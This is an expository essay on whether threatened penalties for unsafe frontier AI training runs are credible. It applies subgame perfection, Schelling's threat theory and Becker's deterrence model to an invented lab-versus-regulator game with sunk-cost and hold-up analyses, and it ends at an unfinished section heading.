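# Are Threatened Penalties for Unsafe AI Training Runs Credible?

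## Threats and the order of moves

A regulator's threat to punish is credible if the regulator would still choose to carry it out after someone had broken the rule. Economists and strategists have studied whether threats are credible since the 1950s, mostly in price wars, wage bargaining and nuclear deterrence. The question now applies to artificial intelligence because legislators are considering penalties for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. American examples include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A lab produces a model through a training run, a long computation that sets the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves.

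A regulator that catches a lab training unsafely could impose a fine, a repair order or a stop order. A repair order makes the lab pause until missing safeguards are in place. A stop order permanently ends the training run or withdraws the finished model. These penalties differ in how much they hurt the lab, and also in how much they hurt the regulator and the public it serves.

A law might require certain safeguards before a large training run begins and provide for a stop order if a lab goes ahead without them. If a lab does so anyway, the regulator may find out only when the lab has paid for most of the run and the model is a few weeks from completion. The regulator must then decide whether to destroy a nearly finished model that businesses, hospitals and perhaps other government agencies expect to use. It could instead order repairs, impose a fine, or practise forbearance, which means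 not imposing a penalty that it could impose. If the lab's managers foresaw a mild response before they started, the threat of a stop order gave them no reason to comply.

In mid-September 2026 there was no text of a federal law with such a power, but senators were working on something close to it. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, writes that the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold. Their draft concerns release rather than training, which if anything worsens the timing problem, because the lab has already paid for the whole run by the time a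 model is ready for release.

Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, proposed rules that would apply earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Such a limit would need a penalty, and the regulator would have to impose that penalty while the lab was still working.

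### Games played in turn

Game theory describes such situations by listing the players, the order in which they move, what each knows when moving, and the payoff each receives at every possible ending. A tree diagram shows the moves, with a node at each point where a player must choose. A player's strategy specifies an action for every node at which that player might have to move, including nodes that play never reaches. A regulator's plan to stop any run that violates the rule is therefore part of its strategy, even if no lab ever violates the rule.

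A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. When players move in turn, a Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that nobody should believe. The textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) demonstrates this with a game between two firms. An entrant decides whether to enter a market that an incumbent has to itself. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent can collude with it to keep prices up, or fight by cutting prices drastically.

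The incumbent earns 300 as a monopolist. Entry costs the entrant 10. If the two collude, they split revenue of 100 evenly, so the entrant ends with 40 and the incumbent with 50. In a price war, neither firm earns any revenue, so the entrant loses 10 and the incumbent gets 0. Each cell below lists the entrant's payoff first.

| | Incumbent's plan: collude if entry occurs | Incumbent's plan: fight if entry occurs |
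|---|---|---|
| Entrant enters | 40, 50 | −10, 0 |
| Entrant stays out | 0, 300 | 0, 300 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent colludes. In the other, the incumbent plans to fight a price war if the entrant enters, and this threat keeps the entrant out, so no price war takes place. Neither firm can gain by changing only its own plan in this second equilibrium. The entrant would lose 10 by entering, and as long as the entrant stays out, the incumbent earns 300 whether it plans to fight or collude.

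Once the entrant has come in, the incumbent gets 50 from colluding and 0 from fighting, so it colludes. This later part of the game is a subgame, which consists of a node at which the players know where they are, together with everything that can follow it. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each player's plan is a best reply to the other players' plans in every subgame, including those never reached. The incumbent's plan to fight can't be part of such an equilibrium, because fighting is not a best reply once the entrant has come in.

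Backward induction finds the plans that pass this test. One works out the last choice, takes it as given, and reasons back to the first. Here the incumbent would collude after entry, so the entrant enters, because it gets 40 by entering and 0 by staying out. The incumbent gets 50, but it would have kept 300 if the entrant had believed its threat to fight. It would therefore give up as much as 250 for a way to commit itself to fighting, and if the commitment worked, it would never have to fight.

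The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced the requirement in 1965, in a paper on competition among a few sellers. He wanted to exclude equilibria that prescribe unreasonable behaviour in parts of the game that play does not reach. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he gave the 1965 idea its present name, "subgame perfect", and proposed a stricter requirement. He also pointed out that one cannot detect subgame perfection in a table of strategies and payoffs like the one above. Such a table leaves out who moves first, and whether the threat is empty depends on the order of moves.

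Rasmusen explains the stricter idea through small mistakes. If entry is certain not to happen, the incumbent is indifferent between planning to fight and planning to collude. If the entrant instead comes in by mistake with a small probability ε, a plan to fight yields 300(1 − ε) on average, while a plan to collude yields 300(1 − ε) + 50ε, which is larger for any ε above zero. This applies fairly directly to regulation. With several labs, complicated rules and honest errors, a regulator has to expect some violations, so it must consider the burden of carrying out its threats.

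A subgame can begin only where the players know which point in the game they have reached. The violation node can start one because the regulator knows of the violation when it chooses how to respond. A regulator that only suspects a violation cannot tell a careless lab from a compliant one, so no subgame can begin at that point. Rasmusen notes that in games with hidden information the whole game is often the only subgame, and subgame perfection then rules nothing out. For those cases, economists use other concepts that also specify what the players believe.

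The formal definition rests on what Rasmusen calls sequential rationality, which combines rational expectations with ignoring sunk costs (money already spent that stopping cannot recover). Each player decides again at every node, considers only future payoffs, and expects the others to do the same. Real officials and managers may not behave this way. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) defended the assumption of rational behaviour because it is productive for theory, and allowed that the results might be "either a good approximation of reality or a caricature". Backward induction is best read as a test of whether a threat is credible without relying on anger, habit or error.

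### Threats, warnings and commitments

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on bargaining and nuclear strategy, described the problem before Selten formalized it. He defined a threat as an assertion that one will do something in a given situation that one would "manifestly prefer not to do" if the situation arose. He suggested the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would want to act anyway. For example, a householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them, but he is making a threat if he says he will shoot.

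Everyday language and most statutes don't separate warnings from threats, but the distinction is useful for sorting penalties. If a regulator would be content to collect a fine from a violator, its announcement of the fine is a warning, and a lab has good reason to believe it. If the regulator would regret issuing a stop order, the announcement is a threat in Schelling's narrower sense, and needs a commitment to make it credible. Schelling used "commitment" broadly, for any manoeuvre that removes the option of backing down, passes the decision to someone with other incentives, or makes backing down the worse choice. His examples include a driver going too fast to stop and an authority that gives the power to punish to sadists. Regulators have milder commitment devices, which change their later choice in advance, remove it or give it to someone else.

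Schelling argued that a threat is believable when the target thinks the threatener cannot avoid carrying it out. Whether or not the target thinks so, comparing how much each side would be hurt adds nothing. He was rejecting the view, roughly that of the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, that a threat is believable when it would hurt the target much more than the threatener.

Rasmusen reaches a similar result with nuisance lawsuits, which a plaintiff brings only in the hope of a settlement. Suppose a trial would cost the plaintiff p and give them a probability γ of winning x. If γx is less than p, the plaintiff will drop the case rather than go to trial. The defendant foresees this and refuses to settle, so the plaintiff never sues. This holds even if a trial would cost the defendant many times more. By the same reasoning, the fact that a stop order could ruin a lab is no evidence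 that a regulator would issue one. The evidence has to concern what the regulator itself would gain or lose by issuing the order.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) also considers what happens when a threat fails. The threat no longer serves a purpose, so both parties have an interest in undoing the commitment, although they may disagree about how. Any room for judgement gives them a way to do so, and the threatened party can see this from the start. Schelling therefore advised tying a threat to visible acts and carefully defined limits, with as little discretion as possible. The Senate draft's power to block models that officials judge unsafe leaves considerable discretion. In a hard case, the officials and the lab may both prefer to find that the model is safe enough. Legislators still have decent reasons to allow discretion. Credibility, the subject of Schelling's advice, is only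 one of their concerns, and a rule precise enough to need no judgement will also catch harmless breaches.

### Credibility and deterrence

A threatened penalty deters a lab only if it is credible, meaning that the regulator would impose it, and large enough to change the lab's choice. A trivial fine can be entirely credible and deter nobody, because the lab pays it and carries on. A stop order would outweigh most of what a lab could gain from haste, but it deters nobody if the lab expects the regulator not to enforce it. Making a penalty larger can also make it less credible. Schelling observed that a threat is "too large" only if its size interferes with its credibility, and gave the example of expensive imprisonment for overtime parking.

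The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get from other activities. Let Y be the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction, and U the offender's utility. The expected utility of offending is then

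pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

A risk-neutral offender is better off committing the offence when G, the gain over the best lawful alternative, is greater than p × f, where p is the probability of punishment and f is its size.

Becker famously inferred from this product that, for risk-neutral offenders, halving p and doubling f leaves deterrence unchanged while saving the state money on police and courts. Taken to its limit, this implies that the state should make the chance of conviction very small and the punishment very large. For AI, that would mean a handful of inspectors and an enormous penalty. This is sound advice only if the state does impose the penalty on the rare violator it catches.

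Becker's model includes the cost of punishing. He put the social cost of a fine at about zero, apart from the expense of collecting it, because someone else receives what the offender loses. Imprisonment also costs other people, who must pay for guards, buildings and food. A stop order is closer to imprisonment in this respect, because it destroys something of value instead of transferring it. In the model, however, society weighs these costs when it sets the level of punishment and the effort it puts into convictions, and punishment then follows from conviction. No one later asks whether punishing a convicted offender is still worthwhile now that the offence is in the past.

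Work on AI regulation can make the same assumption even when it uses the tools of sequential games. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of a general-purpose model and a second firm that adapts it, and solves for their choices by backward induction. It finds that if a safety standard is set below the level the general developer would have reached without regulation, the developer may lower its safety to the standard. The paper treats standards as fixed constraints on both firms and gives the regulator no move after a breach, so it cannot show whether a firm would expect to be punished for one.

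Restoring the missing step takes one more symbol. Let p now stand for the probability that the regulator discovers a violation and can prove it, q for the probability that it then imposes the penalty, and F for the size of the penalty. The threat deters a risk-neutral lab if

p × q × F > G.

Becker's formula is the case in which q equals one. When both sides know the payoffs, q can be found by backward induction. It is one if the regulator does better at the violation node by imposing the penalty than by taking its best alternative, and zero if it does worse. If q is zero, neither more inspectors nor a heavier penalty on paper will deter the lab. Making the penalty heavier may even reduce q to zero, if whatever makes it worse for the lab also makes it worse for the regulator to impose.

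## The game between regulator and lab, solved from its last move

How a regulator responds to a violation depends on its options at the violation node, the point at which it knows of the violation and must choose what to do. A small game with one regulator, one lab and five steps is enough to compare these options.

1. The regulator announces which safeguards a training run needs, and the penalty for leaving them out.
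2. The lab decides whether to start a run.
3. A lab that starts a run trains with the safeguards or without them.
4. If the lab trains without them, the regulator detects the violation with probability p, at a point when the lab has spent most of its money.
5. A regulator that has detected a violation forbears, fines the lab, orders repairs or stops the run. It can also add a fine to a repair order.

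### An invented example

The numbers in the following table are invented and describe no actual lab. Money is in billions of dollars.

| Quantity (invented) | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the finished model to the lab | 8 |
| Value of the finished model to the public, including the lab | 9 |
| Cost of the run | 5, of which the lab has spent 4 at the violation node |
| Cost of safeguards if the lab builds them in from the start | 1.5 |
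| Cost of safeguards if the lab adds them later | 2 |
| Expected harm from a model without safeguards | 6 |
| Fine | 0.6 |
| Litigation cost of collecting the fine | 0.1 |
| Probability p that the regulator detects a violation | 0.5 |

The finished model is worth 9, of which the lab receives 8 and everyone else together receives 1. The expected harm falls entirely on other people. Safeguards remove the harm completely, whether the lab builds them in or adds them later. The regulator never accuses a compliant lab. It wants the largest total for the public, counting a dollar of the lab's profit the same as any other dollar. Both sides know all the numbers and play the game once.

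### What the regulator does after a violation

At the violation node, the lab has already spent 4 and would have to spend 1 more to finish the run. The regulator ignores the 4 because no decision can recover it. If the regulator forbears, the public gets a model worth 9, minus 1 to finish the run and 6 in expected harm, which leaves 2. A stop order yields 0, since there is no model, no harm and no further spending. A repair order gives the public the model without the harm, and subtracting 1 to finish the run and 2 for the late safeguards leaves 6.

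The regulator therefore orders repairs. The lab has the last move and could abandon the run instead of making them. It won't, because it can still get 8 by spending another 3.

So only the repair order is credible. In Schelling's terms, announcing it is a warning, whereas announcing a stop order is a threat, and nothing in the game commits the regulator to carrying it out.

Greater danger would not change this result. If the expected harm were 20 instead of 6, forbearance would be worth −12, which is worse than a stop order. But a repair order would still be worth 6, because repairs remove the harm whatever its size. The regulator would prefer a stop order only if repairs left an expected harm of more than 6.

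A fine only moves money from the lab to the treasury. A regulator that counts both sides' money equally gains nothing from the transfer and loses 0.1 in litigation. A repair order is worth 5.9 to the regulator with a fine and 6 without one, so it drops the fine if the game is played only once, as it would with any litigation cost above zero.

A small additional motive would be enough to make the regulator collect the fine. Suppose it values a dollar in the lab's hands at only w dollars, where w lies between zero and one. Collecting the fine then gains it 0.6 × (1 − w) and costs 0.1, so it collects whenever w is below about 0.83. A law that let the agency keep part of its fines could have a similar effect, as could a wish to show the next lab that it enforces its rules. The stop order would need a much stronger motive, because the regulator does best by ordering repairs whatever value w takes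 between zero and one.

The next table lists the outcomes. The lab's column covers the whole run, including the money it spent before the violation was discovered. The regulator's column includes only payoffs from the violation node onward.

| What happens (invented example) | Lab's profit | Value to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Lab trains with safeguards | 1.5 | no violation |
| Lab violates and the regulator does not notice | 3 | no decision to make |
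| Forbearance | 3 | 2 |
| Fine alone | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Repair order | 1 | 6 |
| Repair order and fine | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| Stop order | −4 | 0 |

### What the lab does before it

The lab can work out the regulator's response in advance. If we assume, generously, that the regulator has some reason to collect the fine, a lab it catches faces both a repair order and a fine. Safe training earns the lab 8 − 5 − 1.5 = 1.5. A violation earns 3 if the regulator misses it and 0.4 if the regulator finds it. With p at 0.5, a violation earns 1.7 on average, which is more than safe training earns, so the lab leaves the safeguards out.

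The reason is easier to see in terms of costs. By violating, the lab saves 1.5 now. With probability p it has to pay 2 for late safeguards plus a fine f. The penalty deters the lab only if

p × (2 + f) > 1.5.

At p = 0.5 and f = 0.6 the left side is 1.3, which is slightly too low to deter the lab. Better detection would deter it once p passed about 0.58. With p still at 0.5, so would a fine above f = 1, the point at which the lab is indifferent. If the regulator drops the fine, as a strict reading of the game implies, p has to exceed 0.75. The value of the model does not appear in the inequality because the lab keeps the model either way. Even a lab with a very valuable model would therefore respond to fairly modest changes in p and f.

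This failure differs from an empty threat. The repair order is credible, and it is the regulator's best option once it has found the violation, but it costs the lab little more than doing the work properly from the start. In the invented example, the lab starts the run without the safeguards and adds them only if the regulator finds out, which happens half the time. Over the whole run, the public gains 2 when the lab repairs the model and loses 2 when nobody notices, for an average of zero before litigation costs. The public would have gained 2.5 if the lab had built in the safeguards from the start.

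A stop order would be heavy enough to deter the lab. It cuts the lab's payoff from 3 to −4, a loss of 7. If the lab is sure the order will follow detection, its expected loss at p = 0.5 is 3.5, more than twice the saving of 1.5. If the lab expects either a stop order or forbearance once it is caught, the stop order deters it as long as the lab thinks it at least 43% likely (1.5 divided by 3.5). If the alternative is a repair order and a fine, a 9% chance is enough. Vague threats could therefore deter a lab that has a little doubt about the regulator's intentions, but a lab that knows the regulator's payoffs as given here puts the chance of a stop order at zero.

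### A flaw that nobody can repair

Some flaws may be impossible to repair, in which case the regulator can't order repairs. Suppose the lab trained its model on material the rule prohibited, and only a new run would remove what the model learned. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the regulator gets 2 from forbearance, 1.9 from a fine and 0 from a stop order, so it forbears. The lab earns 3 by violating the rule, whether or not the regulator catches it, and 1.5 by complying, so it violates.

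More inspectors would be useless here. Even if detection were certain (p = 1), the lab would lose nothing by getting caught, because the regulator would not collect the fine. If the regulator did collect it, the lab would still keep 2.4. To deter the lab, the fine would have to exceed 1.5 if p were 1, or 3 if p were 0.5.

The regulator now does better to issue a stop order only if the expected harm exceeds 8, which is the model's value minus the cost of finishing it. The threat is therefore credible only against the worst violations. If the expected harm is between 0 and 8, the regulator lets the lab finish a model it knows is harmful, because the benefits outweigh the harm.

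The result also depends on whose benefits the regulator counts. The lab gains 7 from the model, while people outside the lab gain 1 and suffer harm of 6. If a dollar of the lab's profit again counts as w dollars, forbearance is worth 7w + 1 − 6, which is negative when w is below about 0.71. A regulator that cared only about people outside the lab would therefore stop the run. Whether an agency thinks this way depends on its legal mandate and politics as much as on economics. A lab that was unsure might reasonably comply, and would do so if it saw at least a roughly 43% chance of facing a regulator that would stop the run.

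The comparison with the repairable flaw also points to a perverse incentive, because a lab that intends to break the rule would do best with a violation that is very hard to undo. The regulator orders late safeguards only while they cost less than the harm of 6 that they prevent. As they become more expensive, a caught lab pays more, but once they cost more than 6, the regulator forbears and the lab pays nothing.

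### Models that assume enforcement

Much of the formal work on AI regulation models only the lab's choice in this game. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical model, in which an organisation either complies at a yearly cost or saves the money and risks a penalty and a loss of reputation. Its illustrative numbers are 100 million Indian rupees for compliance, 2.5 billion for the maximum penalty, 1 billion for the damage to reputation, and a 15% joint chance of a breach, its detection and a sanction. Defecting then costs 525 million rupees on average, so the organisation complies. It would still comply at any joint chance above 2.9%.

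The book infers that the penalties are large enough and that the enforcement board's weak point is detecting breaches. This follows only if the board punishes the breaches it detects. The 15% already includes the chance of a sanction, so we can't tell from it whether the board lacks inspectors or lacks a reason to act on their findings. More inspectors would help only in the first case.

*To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of companies racing to build powerful AI, also treats the penalty as automatic, so nobody has to decide to impose it. In each round, players choose safe or unsafe conduct. Those who choose unsafe conduct face a fixed probability of exposure, and if exposed they earn nothing for that round.

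*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, has the most elaborate model of this kind. In it, a general developer builds an AI system, and a specialist, such as a firm that serves hospitals or law offices, adapts it. Each firm can pay to improve the product's performance and safety, but the specialist can't reduce either below the level the general developer reached. The firms share the revenue, and if either drops out, both get nothing. Before they start, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the general developer, the specialist or both.

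In the paper's basic example, each firm gets half of the revenue, each unit of safety in the final product brings in one unit of revenue, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Performance follows the same pattern but is separate from safety, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875 from safety.

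A minimum of 0.4 for the specialist alone makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeds that level. The general developer can now add no safety and leave the specialist to supply the full 0.4. It then earns half of 0.4, or 0.2, which is more than 0.1875. The specialist still makes a small profit on safety, so it stays in the market, and the product's safety falls to 0.4. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. They prove that some minimum backfires in every game with quadratic costs in which both firms would have invested in both performance and safety without the rule.

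Rules for both firms can have the opposite effect. In the same example, the firms' combined profit is highest when the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1. Each then earns 0.25 from safety, and the product is twice as safe as before. Each firm wanted to invest more but could not rely on the other, and the rule makes that reliance possible. The paper describes such regulation as a commitment device for the firms.

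Both results assume that the rules are enforced, because the paper's equations exclude any choice below the minimum. Suppose the general developer has brought the product to 0.5 and the specialist expects no punishment for ignoring its minimum. The specialist then adds 0.25 instead of 0.5 and earns 0.3125 instead of 0.25. That leaves the general developer with 0.125, less than it would have earned with no rule at all, so it would not have invested 0.5 unless something forced it to. The backfiring disappears too. If the specialist could ignore its minimum of 0.4, a general developer that added nothing would end up with a product at 0.25 and a profit of 0.125, so it would do better to keep adding 0.25. If neither firm believes in the penalties, both behave as if there were no regulation.

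Whether weak rules backfire also depends on how one models the market. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one provider that sells access to its model to several competing firms, bargains with each over the fee, and invests in safety before they do. Errors become rarer as either side collects more safety data. A minimum safety level for the provider or for its customers then raises investment in safety, and weak rules do not backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's quadratic costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. But a strict rule lowers profits and may drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. It also treats the minimum as binding, so it doesn't show what happens when firms expect leniency.

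Models of frontier development make the same simplification. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares rules for how developers divide their computing power between safety research and making models more capable. Minimum requirements for safety lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, depending on which of ten versions of the safety technology one assumes. The paper acknowledges that it idealises enforcement and that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research even when computing power is visible. These reductions therefore assume that developers obey the rules, which a developer that expected nothing worse than a repair order might not do.

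### Models in which regulators can decline to enforce

A different group of models gives the regulator a choice. The oldest type is the inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to inspect and a citizen decides whether to break the law, neither knowing the other's choice. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out the standard solution. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because inspecting is a waste of money if the citizen always obeys, and the citizen has no reason to obey if the inspector never inspects. In equilibrium both sides randomise, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. The crime rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching an offender, so the size of the penalty affects only how often the inspector inspects.

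In the invented example, p is then no longer fixed at 0.5. Finding a repairable violation is worth 4 to the regulator, because it gets 6 with repairs and 2 without them. If an inspection costs k and always detects a violation when there is one, the lab violates with probability k/4. When repair orders are the only penalty, the regulator inspects 75% of the time. Adding the fine of 0.6 lowers that to 58% and hardly changes the rate of violations. When nobody can repair the flaw, the regulator would forbear even after finding it, so it has no reason to inspect.

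This solution makes the demanding assumption that players calculate exact probabilities and stick to them. Evolutionary game theory assumes only that members of a population copy those who are doing better, so a strategy spreads for as long as it outperforms the alternative. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) built a model of this kind in *Trust AI Regulation?*, with three populations. Users adopt an AI system or avoid it, developers build it safely or unsafely, and regulators enforce the rules or avoid the effort of doing so.

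In the basic version, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce anything. Let c be the cost of enforcing, v the further cost of punishing an unsafe developer, x the share of users who adopt AI, and y the share of developers who build it safely. Enforcing changes a regulator's payoff by

−c − x(1 − y)v,

which is negative for all values of x and y. Regulators stop enforcing, and developers then stop paying for safety. Users go on adopting the product if even an unsafe version does them some good, and avoid it otherwise. The severity of the punishment does not appear in the expression, because only developers feel it. Alalawi and colleagues accordingly find that harsher punishment does nothing to rescue the system. This is the same conclusion that backward induction gives for a fine that costs money to collect and brings the regulator no benefit.

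They then add a reward b for each unsafe developer that a regulator catches. The change in payoff becomes −c + x(1 − y)(b − v). In one set of simulations c is 0.5 and b − v is 1.5, so if all users adopt AI, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers prefer safety only while more than a third of regulators enforce. The two populations can then cycle. When enough developers are unsafe, regulators start enforcing, which makes developers more careful. Regulators then have too few unsafe developers to catch, so they stop enforcing and unsafe development returns.

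Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, had already found a similar weakness in a scheme in which governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. A private regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests, and developers can see its decision. Good tests cost the regulator 1 and catch an unsafe developer with probability 0.6, while poor tests cost nothing and catch nobody. In the range of risks the paper focuses on, developers are careful under a good regulator and careless under a poor one. If the government pays 1.2 for each violator caught, a good regulator loses 1 because the developers it watches commit no violations. A poor regulator breaks even, so no regulator invests in good tests.

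Bova and colleagues propose paying every regulator the 1.2 in advance and taking it back from any that misses a violation. A good regulator then earns 0.2 and a poor one nothing. By backward induction, all regulators should invest. In the evolutionary simulations many do, though some drift back into complacency. The scheme works because it pays for deterrence even when there are no offenders. It relies on the government to discover the violations its regulators missed and reclaim the money, so the government's threat to reclaim it must also be credible. The penalty for developers is automatic as well. In the simulations, a careless developer that gets caught has to slow down to half the safe speed or stop, and the regulator never considers whether to let it off.

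In another version of the model by Alalawi and colleagues, users can give regulators the missing motive to enforce. Regulators' records are assumed to be public, and users adopt AI only under a regulator that enforces, so a regulator's funding, worth 4, now depends on its own conduct. When all users behave this way and all developers are safe, a regulator gains 4 − c by enforcing, where c is the cost of enforcement. If c is 0.5, the gain is 3.5, and the simulations end with enforcement, safe development and trust. If c is 5, the regulator loses 1 by enforcing, and the arrangement fails. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible for frontier models because evaluators need scarce experts and a great deal of computing power.

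Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, reach a comparable threshold for a government that polices AI companies spreading false information. The government keeps regulating if the basic benefit of regulating plus the loss it would suffer from inaction exceeds the cost. In one simulation the benefit is 2, the loss is 1 and the cost is 8, so the government gives up. Neither the benefit nor the loss depends on whether companies are currently lying, so compliance doesn't remove the government's reason to regulate, and the cycle from the reward model need not occur. The assumption that the loss stays the same when companies comply is convenient and perhaps optimistic, since voters may not punish a government for neglecting a problem they can't see. Companies can also remain truthful after the government has given up, if sales and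 reputation are worth more to them than the cost of accuracy.

In all these models, the regulator's reason not to enforce is the expense of inspecting and punishing. None of them includes the loss of a valuable product. Their regulators also choose a general enforcement policy, whereas a regulator at the violation node must decide about one nearly finished AI system. An agency with ample funds and a strict policy could satisfy every condition in these papers and still hesitate to issue a stop order.

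Publicity may partly substitute for enforcement. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) adds journalists and other commentators to the model of users, developers and regulators. When commentators report accurately on developers, users avoid unsafe products. Unsafe developers then get a payoff of zero and safe ones get 3.5, so developers choose safety even though regulators have stopped enforcing. When commentators report accurately on regulators instead, enforcement continues under most conditions, except where enforcement is very costly and even unsafe AI benefits users somewhat. If commentators gain little from accuracy and lose little from mistakes, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development increases.

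This substitute for punishment relies on customers who can refuse the product and want to because its flaws would hurt them. In the invented example, the harm falls on the public, including people who never use the model, and the lab's customers might be happy with it. A lab in the middle of a training run also has no sales of that model to lose yet.

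## What the lab's sunk costs change

In the invented example, the lab has spent 4 of the model's total cost of 5 by the time it reaches the violation node. A rational lab and a rational regulator both ignore the 4 already spent, but the spending still changes the game because the lab can now finish the model for 1, a fifth of the original cost.

Suppose a model has a flaw that nobody can repair, so the only choice is to finish the model or give it up. Let s be the amount the lab has spent so far. Finishing costs another 5 − s, and the finished model is worth 8 to the lab, so the lab gains 8 − (5 − s), or 3 + s. The public, including the lab, gets a model worth 9 and suffers an expected harm of 6, so its gain is 9 − 6 − (5 − s), or s − 2.

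| Spent so far (invented example) | Lab's gain from finishing | Public's gain from finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 |

Suppose the law imposes a fine of 5 on any lab that finishes an unsafe run, and the regulator is certain to collect it. No lab that understood this would start such a run, because it would lose 2, whereas a safe run would earn it 1.5. But a lab may misread the rule, or discover only midway that its run is unsafe. If it has spent 4 by then, it gains 7 by finishing and pays 5, so it finishes. To make it stop, the fine would have to exceed 3 + s, where s is the amount the lab has already spent. A fine for starting an unsafe run has no effect at this stage, because the lab owes it whether or not it finishes.

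### The regulator's crossover point

A regulator that counts total welfare makes the same kind of comparison. Before the start it would refuse the unsafe run, because 9 − 5 − 6 = −2. Once the lab has spent more than 2 of the 5, it would let the lab finish. Let V be the model's value to the public, C the full cost of the run and H the expected harm. The crossover comes when the lab has spent

C + H − V.

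The expected harm is the same before and after this point. In the invented example, the regulator would allow the run from the outset if the expected harm is below 4, and would stop it however late it found out if the harm is above 9. Between 4 and 9, the decision depends on when the regulator finds out. This is one reason to approve a run in stages, before the lab spends the money. If the flaw is repairable, timing doesn't change the decision, because a repair order is worth 4 more to the public than forbearance at every stage.

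The crossover gives a lab that means to break the rule a reason to hurry. Suppose the regulator will certainly inspect on a known date. A lab working at a steady pace would have spent 1.5 by then, and the regulator would stop it, so it would lose that 1.5. A lab that had spent 2.5 by then would be allowed to finish and would earn 3. Since safe training earns 1.5, the lab could waste up to 1.5 on hurrying and still do better than by complying.

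*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get more plants under construction before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licence, the executive said, the industry would have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody in their right mind would stop it. Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, and it is if past spending is the reason to continue. But a nearly complete plant may be worth more than it would cost to finish, so the tactic can also work on a rational regulator.

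To get past the crossover, the lab has to use up resources that have other uses, not just pay early. A lab could sign a non-refundable contract for all its computing time on the first day. The whole 5 would then be sunk for the lab, and only a fine above 8 would make it give up. But the computing company could still sell the unused hours to someone else, so the public would have lost almost nothing, and a regulator that counts total welfare would stop the run as readily as before.

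### When sunk costs weaken the lab

Sunk costs can also make a company easier to coerce. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and utility regulation is a standard example. A power company can't move a plant after building it. If the regulator then cuts the price of electricity to slightly more than the cost of fuel and wages, the company will keep generating, because it would earn even less by shutting down. Companies that foresee this build less, or ask for legal guarantees of a fair return before they build.

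A lab in the middle of a run is in a similar position. In the invented example, the lab would walk away before starting if safeguards cost more than 3. After spending 4, it would pay up to 7 for repairs, because it would otherwise lose a model it can finish for 1. A fine would also have to reach 7 to make the lab give up. Sunk spending therefore makes the lab more willing to pay for repairs and harder to force into abandoning the run.

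Which effect dominates depends mainly on what the regulator demands. Sunk costs help the regulator if it wants repairs and has the legal power to block the run until the lab makes them. The lab will comply, and the regulator is willing to insist because it wants the repairs. But sunk costs hurt the regulator if it wants the lab to abandon the run and can only impose fines, because the fine needed to stop the run keeps growing.

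A regulator might also demand a large payment to let the lab finish a model with an unrepairable flaw. The lab would pay up to 7 if it believed the regulator would otherwise stop the run. Past the crossover, it has no reason to believe this, because the regulator gains 2 by letting the run finish and nothing by stopping it. Only a regulator that cared much less about the lab's profits than about everyone else's welfare could make the demand credibly.

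The hold-up effect also depends on whether the lab can leave. A partly trained model is a set of files, which a lab could in principle copy to a data centre in another country. If moving cost 1, the lab would rather move than make repairs costing 2, unless the law could still be enforced against it abroad. The effect is strongest for a lab that depends on a particular site, a particular government's permission or customers in one country.

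Hold-up can hurt compliant labs too. A lab that built in the safeguards from the start expects to earn 1.5. A new demand that costs more than 1.5 turns the project into a loss, yet near the end of the run the lab will still meet demands costing up to 7. Labs that expect this may never start, or may build their next data centre elsewhere. A regulator that wants investment therefore has to limit what it can demand late in a run.

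### How much a stopped run would lose

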